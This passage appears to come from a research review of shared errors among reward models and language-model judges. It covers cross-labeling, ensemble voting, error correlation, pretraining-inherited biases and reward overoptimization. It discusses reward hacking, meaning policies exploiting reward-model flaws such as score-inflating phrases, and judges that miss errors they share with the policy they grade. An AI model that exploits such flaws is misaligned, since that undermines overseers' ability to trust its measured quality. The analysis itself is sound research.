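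The older method did worse in this test. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on each dataset with different random seeds, then flipped the 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of labels with the lowest average score gap. They reported only the best of these four settings, but flipping still lowered the score on three datasets and raised it by just 0.005 on UltraFeedback.

Developers nevertheless use such votes on a large scale. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes a reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs relabeled by an ensemble of reward models, then on about 350,000 higher-quality pairs. Where the ensemble's label differed from a human label in the second set, Cohere moved the pair to the first set instead of discarding it.

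*Skywork-Reward-V2* trains one reward model on labels that language models wrote with guidance from human preferences, and another only on pairs that people have verified. The two models then select further pairs based on whether the labels match their own judgments. Because the second model never trains on AI labels, it can't learn mistakes from them, as two models that exchange all their labels can.

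### One policy, two sources of labels

Most experiments in which models write all the labels train policies to solve math problems. Researchers can compare the policies' final answers with the correct ones, so the effects of wrong labels are easy to measure.

*Co-rewarding* tests two ways to separate a single policy from its own labels. In version I, a second language model rewords each problem. The policy answers each wording eight times, and the most common answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. In version II, a copy of the policy produces the labels. At each step, the copy's weights move toward the policy's current weights by about 1 percent of the difference at the start of training and much less toward the end.

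The table shows accuracy averaged over four math tests. MATH and DAPO are the training problem sets, and the models are Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Source of the labels | Qwen, MATH | Llama, MATH | Qwen, DAPO | Llama, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.3 | 39.7 | 65.0 | 40.7 |
| Majority on the same wording | 58.6 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| Both wordings, each labeling itself | 59.8 | 40.0 | – | – |
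| Version I: the other wording | 60.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 36.1 |
| Fixed copy of the original model | 58.5 | 39.3 | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Version II: slow-moving copy | 60.3 | 40.6 | 61.3 | 39.0 |

The third row is the control for version I: the policy trains on the same problems in both wordings, but the labels don't cross. For both models, most of version I's gain over ordinary majority voting came from the additional wordings. Crossing the labels added only 0.5 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Version I did not prevent collapse on DAPO, where Qwen ended slightly below ordinary majority voting.

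Version II stayed stable on both sets and did better than a fixed copy in every column. Its slow-moving copy improves with the policy. If the policy suddenly shifted toward giving the same answer to every problem, the shift would take many steps to reach the labels. The copy has no independent knowledge, though, because it starts as the same model and all its later changes come from the policy. On DAPO, training Qwen on correct answers still gave almost 4 points more than Version II.

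### Learning from a group's final answer

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate policies, based on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models answer each problem in turn, and each can read the earlier answers. The last answer, y_N, serves as the group's answer. The order of the models changes at random between passes through the data.

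For each earlier answer yᵢ to a problem x, the method computes how much that answer raises its author's probability of producing the group's answer:

rᵢ = ln pᵢ(y_N | x, yᵢ) − ln pᵢ(y_N | x)

Each model except the last then trains on its own answer with a weight of σ(−rᵢ/3), which is 0.27 when rᵢ = 3 and 0.73 when rᵢ = −3. The last model trains on its own answer at full weight.

The loss that Feng and colleagues give rewards a model for repeating the answer it has just written, so a larger weight strengthens an answer that made the group's answer less likely. This conflicts with their stated purpose for the weights, which is to correct a model more when its answer is out of line with the group's. If the method works as written, its benefit more likely comes from training mostly on answers the model wrote after reading its peers' attempts.

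The table averages the accuracy of the three models in percent.

| Test | Before training | Self-training | Training on majority answers | Peer-predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500, integer answers only | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Peer-predictive training had the highest average on every test, though the gains are small and uneven. On MultiArith, Gemma scored 57.5 percent after peer-predictive training and 57.3 after self-training, and each figure varied by about 3 points between random seeds. Qwen's gain was clearer, at 90.2 percent compared with 83.2. No baseline lets the models read each other's answers with equal weights, so the results can't show whether the weighting helps. The models also trained on the test problems, without the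 correct answers, so they might improve less on new problems.

The experiment also shows why a simple majority vote can be a poor source of training labels. Before training, the majority vote of the three models was right on 72.9 percent of MultiArith problems, while Qwen alone was right on 85.8 percent. Qwen was also 6 to 7 points more accurate than the vote on the other two tests. If Qwen had trained on the majority answers, it would have used labels less accurate than its own.

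### Two policies that reward each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mutual cross-labeling. Two policies with no shared weights answer the same problems, and each earns a reward when its answer matches the other's most common answer. Neither sees the other's reasoning. Across seven tests of math, coding and knowledge, this raised average accuracy by 3.0 to 7.9 points, depending on the starting model, and beat the best other method without correct labels by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The accuracy of the exchanged labels stayed stable, while training a model on its own majority answers eventually collapsed.

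These experiments also offer better evidence on model families than the reward-model pairings do. Before training, models from different families shared fewer mistakes than models from the same family. During training, two models from the same family soon agreed on most problems, while models from different families kept disagreeing more often and were more accurate for most of the run. But these models were policies solving problems with definite answers, and two reward models from different families could still both favor long or confident responses.

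Rewards can also work when only one model scores the other. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) scores a policy's responses by how probable they are under a separate model that doesn't train. Stronger scoring models gave better results, and one with random weights did worse than every trained one, so the benefit depends on what the scoring model has learned and not just on the reward coming from outside the policy.

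Yang and colleagues also analyze a simplified case that shows which mistakes an exchange can correct. Two models answer a single problem, and all wrong answers count as one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' probabilities of answering correctly. Each model gives K answers, where K is odd, and q₂ is the probability that most of model 2's answers are right. Under their assumptions, the log odds of a correct answer from model 1, ℓ₁ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)), change at the rate

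dℓ₁/dt = η(2q₂ − 1)f₁

where η is the learning rate and f₁ is a positive number that depends on how varied model 1's answers are. Model 1 therefore improves when p₂ is above one half and gets worse when p₂ is below it. The same holds for model 2 with the roles reversed.

If one model starts above one half and the other below, they pull each other in opposite directions. With equal learning rates, the pulls balance when p₁ + p₂ = 1. Both models end up right if the sum is above 1 and wrong if it is below.

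| Starting probabilities of a correct answer | Each model trains on its own majority | Each trains on the other's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | one right, one wrong | both right |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | one right, one wrong | both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | both wrong | both wrong |

A peer can thus correct a learner's mistake if it gives the right answer more consistently than the learner gives the wrong one. If the learner is more consistent, the mistake spreads to the peer. If both models are usually wrong, as in the last row, each rewards the other's mistake, and only what they learn from other problems could correct it.

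## Errors that all the models share

A shared error is a mistake that all the models make on the same example and in the same direction. Two models that reward each other's mistake, as in the simplified case from *Co-RL*, have a shared error. A preference pair can be ranked wrongly in only one way, so two reward models that misrank the same pair always share an error.

Suppose two reward models are both wrong on the same 10 percent of pairs, perhaps because both favor long answers, and each makes independent errors on 10 percent of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19 percent of all pairs. The pairs divide as follows.

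| Outcome | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72.9% |
| Both wrong because of the common cause | 10.0% |
| Both wrong by coincidence | 0.9% |
| The models disagree | 16.2% |

If a developer keeps only the labels on which the models agree, 83.8 percent of the pairs remain, and 13 percent of their labels are wrong (10.9/83.8). If the models had the same error rate but erred independently, only about 5 percent would be wrong. The common cause accounts for 53 percent of each model's mistakes before filtering and 92 percent afterward, so training on nearly all the wrong labels that remain would reinforce the same bias.

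Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

| Models | Pairs on which all agree | Wrong labels among those | Wrong labels if the majority labels every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.7% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 63.1% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 9 | 44.9% | 22.3% | 10.1% |

If a label is kept only when all the models agree, each added model removes some correct labels through its own mistakes, but the errors that all the models share remain. With nine models, the unanimous labels are less accurate than those of a single model. A majority vote does better, but its error rate can't fall below the 10 percent of pairs that every model gets wrong.

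### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

The same split applies to scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each model's score as the true quality of the response plus an error, after putting all the models on a common scale. Let J be the number of models, s² the variance of each model's error, and r the average correlation between two models' errors. Adding up the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances gives the variance of the average error:

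(1/J²) × (J s² + J(J − 1) r s²) = s² (1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

With independent errors, this is s²/J, which shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows. With a positive correlation, it never falls below r s². Another way to express this is the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would have the same error variance:

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no ensemble can be worth more than 1/r = 2.

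Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. If no model scores all the responses to a prompt too high or too low, its expected value is

s² (1 − r)(J − 1)/J

The two expressions add up to s², so each model's error variance consists of a part that remains in the average score and a part that appears as disagreement. The next table gives three examples, each with four models, where each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part.

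| Variance of the shared part | Variance of each model's own part | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.05 |

The first two ensembles disagree equally, but the second's average error has 13 times the variance of the first's. The third's average error has almost as much variance as the second's, even though its low disagreement makes it look the most trustworthy of the three.

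No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared part. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. If they add h to the true quality q and subtract it from every model's error e, each score stays the same:

(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e

For example, suppose every model scores a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may really be one point better, or the short answer may be one point better and every model adds two points for length. Both cases produce the same scores, so a developer can't tell them apart using disagreement or any other statistic computed from the scores. The developer needs either a label from outside the group or an assumption that rules out one of the cases. Conditional independence is such an assumption, and it let Dasgupta and colleagues derive a bound on error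 from agreement.

Afrin and Shihab also estimated the effective number for four reward models, two built on DeBERTa (an older and smaller language model) and the others on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. It was 1.56 for responses from one small policy and 1.49 for responses from another. Since they couldn't observe true quality, they used a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, as a stand-in. As they point out, any noise in the stand-in enters every model's estimated error equally and therefore looks like a shared error. If s² is 1 and r is 0.3, four models have an effective number of 2.1, but a stand-in with independent noise of variance 0.6 would lower the estimate to 1.5. The estimate could also be too high. If the stand-in overrates long answers as much as the four models do, that bias cancels out of their estimated errors.

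### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Most measurements of shared errors come from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Across pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, when both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option an average of 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices.

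More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option on about 60 percent of the questions both get wrong. This rises to about 74 percent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the corresponding increase was 5 percentage points. Coming from the same company added 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Some similarities had no obvious explanation. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the models.

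Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. For two equally accurate models that give definite answers to two-option questions, the measure equals the error correlation r. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. On both of their test sets, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

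Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects training when one model labels data for another. Small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters first learned a task from correct labels, then labeled data for larger models with 7 to 9 billion. Across 12 combinations of models and 15 tasks, the larger models improved from 75.1 to 82.5 percent accuracy on average, although the smaller models were only 79.2 percent accurate. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two models' initial mistakes were least alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

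To see what the larger models had learned from the small models' labels, the researchers trained copies of the larger models on correct labels. On test examples that the copy got wrong and the small model got right, the larger models trained on the small models' labels were right 42 percent of the time, which suggests that they had learned something from those labels that they wouldn't have learned from correct labels alone. On examples that the small model got wrong and the copy got right, they were right 72 percent of the time, so they had not simply copied the small model's mistakes. This is good evidence that a peer with different mistakes is useful, even if it is less accurate than the learner could become.

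A judge can also share errors with the policy it scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Even after they controlled for accuracy, each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports related favoritism in pairwise comparisons for all four model families tested. Adding a second judge from the policy's own family may therefore do little to expose the policy's mistakes.

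### Do these results carry over to preference judgments?

Findings about shared errors on multiple-choice tests might not carry over to preference pairs. Kim and colleagues mainly measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a preference pair this always happens, because there is only one wrong answer, so the useful measure is how often both models are wrong at once. Multiple-choice tests can also create similarities of their own. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

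*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the most direct test on preference pairs. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The preference pairs came from one of these, RewardBench. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations. The reference answer for these three datasets is the majority view of 100 people.

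| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges' errors were most correlated on the preference pairs, where nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. On three of the datasets, the vote was less accurate than the best judge, though a developer would need correct labels to know which judge that was. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped. Having the judges reason step by step on MNLI raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

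A correlation of 0.44 is too high for Wang and Zhou's guarantee. If a peer and a learner are equally accurate, the peer would correctly rank at most 56 percent of the pairs that the learner misranks. The guarantee requires 75 percent, or 60 percent with 15 peer labels per human label.

However, Kohli's judges were general-purpose models that read both responses together, and all nine leaned toward whichever response was labeled A. Judges that all favor A will err together on pairs where B is better. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have this bias, so the errors of trained reward models might be less correlated on the same pairs.

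Two other measurements avoid that problem. The effective numbers that Afrin and Shihab report for trained reward models correspond to a correlation of 0.52 to 0.56. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a subjective judgment more like a preference. The researchers then compared the ratings with labels they had assigned by hand. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Both figures may be too high because of noise in the stand-in or the hand labels. The exact correlation is uncertain, but all three measurements suggest that models often share errors in preference judgments too.

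### When the reference label is wrong

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

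Even a few wrong reference labels can greatly inflate the measured correlation between two models' errors. Suppose two models judge preference pairs with 95 percent accuracy and make fully independent mistakes, but 4 percent of the reference labels are wrong. On most of the mislabeled pairs, both models are right but are counted as wrong. Each model then has a measured error rate of 8.6 percent, and the measured error correlation is 0.40. For two models that are 75 percent accurate, the same rate of wrong labels produces a correlation of only 0.05.

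Wrong reference labels could therefore explain some of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, and part of the 0.44 correlation on RewardBench, where even the best judge contradicted 4.5 percent of the labels. But they probably don't explain all of it. On the MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed on the answer, and the reference is most reliable, Kohli's nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30.

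Models share errors even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If all three give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three miss by the same amount, even if 70 percent was the best possible forecast. The correlations therefore reflect both shared misconceptions and unpredictable outcomes.

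### When every model is wrong

Correlations between two models at a time don't determine how often a larger group is unanimously wrong. The next table shows two groups of three models that label 100 pairs. In both groups, each model is wrong on 20, and any two are both wrong on 8. In group A, all three models miss the same 8 pairs, while in group B, each combination of two models misses a different 8, so all three are never wrong on the same pair.

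| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| All three right | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong labels among the unanimous ones | 8 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Wrong labels from a majority vote | 8 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Both groups have an error correlation of 0.25, an effective number of 2 and 64 unanimous labels. In group A one in eight of those labels is wrong, while in group B all of them are right. The majority vote is the better choice for labeling every pair in group A, but in group B it is worse than any single model. A developer who knew only the error rates and the correlations couldn't choose between the two methods.

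Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models and measures its size in practice. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every two models predicted only 2.3 percent. For two models, a simpler version of the prediction was accurate, but the gap widened as Chen added models. The explanation Chen offers has the same form as the calculation at the start of this section. If all models fail together on a share π of problems and independently at a rate a on the rest, m models all fail on a share

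π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As m grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving π. With only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent, and some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys.

Kohli's data contain the same pattern. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had made mistakes independently, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. A unanimous label is still much more likely to be correct than a disputed one, since the majority was wrong on 37 percent of the other items. But a filter that accepts unanimous labels would let 29 wrong answers through, and comparing the judges' answers could not catch them.

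### Hard questions and shared biases

Models can make the same mistakes because some preference pairs are hard for all of them, but a large group will rarely all be wrong on the same pair unless something biases them in the same direction. Suppose models are 95 percent accurate on the easy 60 percent of pairs and guess on the hard 40 percent, with no common bias. Two such models have an error correlation of 0.27, and 14 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong, close to the 13 percent in the opening example. But when nine such models agree, only 0.2 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 22 percent in the opening example. The rate is so low because nine models that are guessing rarely all guess the same way.

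Chen's results on 79 graduate-level science questions also show the effect of guessing. When the questions were multiple-choice, every question had at least one model that got it right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. A lucky guess among a few options can hide the fact that none of the models can solve the question. Guessing on a preference pair succeeds half the time, so when all the models get a pair wrong, it is a stronger sign of bias.

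Direct estimates suggest that question difficulty is a minor cause of shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed on each item, then shuffled each judge's mistakes among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation between judges' errors on MNLI fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and 0.06 is roughly the correlation that difficulty alone would produce. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli's measure is imperfect because the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

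Bradley's data also suggest that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. All 37 models failed on 160 questions with ten options each. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share ranged from about 23 percent to 100 percent.

### Architecture and model family

Models with the same architecture make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 8 percentage points, in addition to the effect of a shared company. But models with the same architecture often start from the same pretrained weights, so this figure may partly reflect what they learned in pretraining. Goel and colleagues studied Mamba, which processes text differently from the transformers behind most language models, and concluded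 that switching to it may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

Using models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, the error correlation between two judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between two from different families on MNLI, and 0.11 higher on RewardBench. The three pairs with the most correlated errors on MNLI each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from pairing reward models of different families.

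A second model is still better than a second sample from the same model. When Chen sampled the best model repeatedly, the errors in its answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when Chen ignored accuracy and tried every combination of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average worse than the best of the three, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

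### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, and developers pretrain most language models on overlapping collections of public text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. If two reward models learned the same false claim in pretraining, both may prefer the response that repeats it, in which case neither can correct the other.

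Reward models inherit values as well as facts from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as we would expect if the rankings reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

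The same difference already existed in the base models. Christian and colleagues compared how probable Llama and Gemma find each word. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with the reward, so the reward can be recovered from the two models' probabilities:

reward = constant + β × ln(new probability / old probability)

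Here β is a positive scale factor. If Gemma is the old model and Llama the new one, the formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model would use don't dominate. With this weighting, "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

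To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, one study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same pairs with the same settings. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference in values between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 pairs from a second dataset largely removed the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In another set of reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the base model, a clear difference remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

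These inherited differences can help with peer checking. A Llama reward model and a Gemma one can disagree about an answer that stresses independence over family, and the disagreement can alert a developer to a preference that didn't come from the human labels. Comparing two Llama reward models would probably miss it. But Christian and colleagues' method only detects values on which base models differ. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned the same bias from the web, comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues test the role of pretraining more directly by varying its random seed, as the next section describes.

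### What reward models learn from the same preference data

Preference data can make reward models more alike in both good and bad ways. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, training on the same pairs reduced the models' inherited biases by moving the Llama reward model toward communion words and the Gemma one toward agency words. But if the human labels had favored long answers, the same training would have given both models that bias. Using more of the same preference data can therefore replace errors that one model could catch in the other with shared errors that neither can catch.

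Random labeling mistakes may also contribute to shared errors, although a peer should be able to average them out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped at random. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 50 percent, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. At 50 percent, the labels contain no information about which response people prefer, so the reward models can't have learned this preference for length from them. It may come from the base model, in which case two reward models trained on separate but noisy labels could still share the same length bias.

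An experiment could separate these causes by training reward models on every combination of two base models and two preference datasets, then measuring how often any two of the reward models misrank the same pairs. Christian and colleagues have already trained Llama and Gemma reward models on two datasets that don't overlap and released the models, but they measured how the models rank single words. To compare the models' mistakes, researchers would also need ordinary preference pairs, each labeled by enough people to make the reference labels reliable.

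## What happens when a policy is optimized against several reward models

A reward model can be accurate on held-out preference pairs and still fail when a policy trains against it. Held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, while optimization favors the highest-scoring responses, including ones the model overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes a reward model give it the top score. Only 0.2 percent of pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n sampling returns a response with the phrase whenever one appears among the samples. This happens on 6 percent of prompts with 64 samples and on 63 percent with 1,000.

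A second reward model helps if a different phrase inflates its scores. If each phrase occurs independently in one response in a thousand, only one response in a million contains both and can get inflated scores from both models. When a response needs high scores from both, best-of-1,000 sampling finds such a response on 0.1 percent of prompts. If the same phrase inflates both models' scores, the rate stays at 63 percent, as with one model.

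### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy.

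Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score's rise above its starting value followed these formulas for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training pairs raised the gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance.

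They discuss several reasons why the gold score falls behind the proxy score. The simplest is random error. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the observed fall in quality to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. A peer is more likely to correct random error than this kind of mistake, because two models trained on the same pairs may both learn to reward length.

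They also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models are substantially correlated. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, exploiting that error registers as an improvement. Overoptimization relative to human judgment could therefore be worse than the gold score suggests.

### Combining five scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues adapted this setup to test ensembles. They compared three ways to combine the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a weight w times the variance. The last two are conservative because a response needs high scores across the ensemble to get a high combined score.

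The next table applies these rules, and the median, to made-up scores from five reward models. The first response is good and the other two are worthless.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| One model overrates it | 6.0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.69 |
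| All five overrate it | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Because a single model gives the second response 6 points, the mean ranks it above the good one. The other rules avoid this mistake, but all four put the third response first.

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model with 7 billion, and proxy reward models that in most experiments had 44 million. The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues ran the main comparisons with clean labels and again with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random, to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

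In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single proxies when labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when some were flipped. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did with flipped labels.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no reduction in the gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

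Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five scores during reinforcement learning. With flipped labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only about 20 percent when the policy trained on the variance-penalized score. So a policy that trains on the mean can move toward responses that only some of the models overrate, and the variance penalty largely prevents this.

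The design favored ensembles, though, because Coste and colleagues added only random labeling errors. Taking the lowest score wouldn't have helped against a systematic error that all five proxies had learned.

### Reward models with equal accuracy but different favorites

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The random seed determined the model's initial weights and its sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

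The experiment covered three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it continues a conversation as an assistant, with preference pairs from Anthropic. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes documents, and the reward model scores whether the document supports the summary.

The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on TL;DR and 69.2 percent on Helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. They diverged under optimization. In the table below, which covers the largest models on TL;DR, one model picks the best of n summaries. The table lists how much higher that model and other models score the picked summary than an average one.

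| Samples | The model that picked | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

In every row, 89 or 90 percent of the gain also appears under models with the same pretraining, and 76 percent appears under models with different pretraining. The formula for random error predicts this pattern, in which a fixed share of each extra point is noise. About a tenth of the gain is specific to one fine-tuning run, and another 13 percent or so to one pretraining run. The remaining 76 percent includes both true quality and any error common to all 25 models.

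The row for two samples also shows how often the models disagree on an ordinary pair. Two models preferred different summaries 22 percent of the time when their pretraining differed and 14 percent when it was the same. If the models are as accurate on these pairs as on the held-out ones, the 22 percent rate implies that their errors have a correlation of about 0.46 and that each model correctly ranks only 38 percent of the pairs the other misranks. For models with the same pretraining, that share is 25 percent.

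Wang and Zhou's guarantee requires 75 percent, and it would still require more than 50 percent with any number of peer labels. Mistakes in the human labels probably make the correlation look higher than it is, but these models are far from meeting the condition. Changing the pretraining seed helps, but two models pretrained on the same kind of text and fine-tuned on the same pairs still share most of their apparent mistakes.

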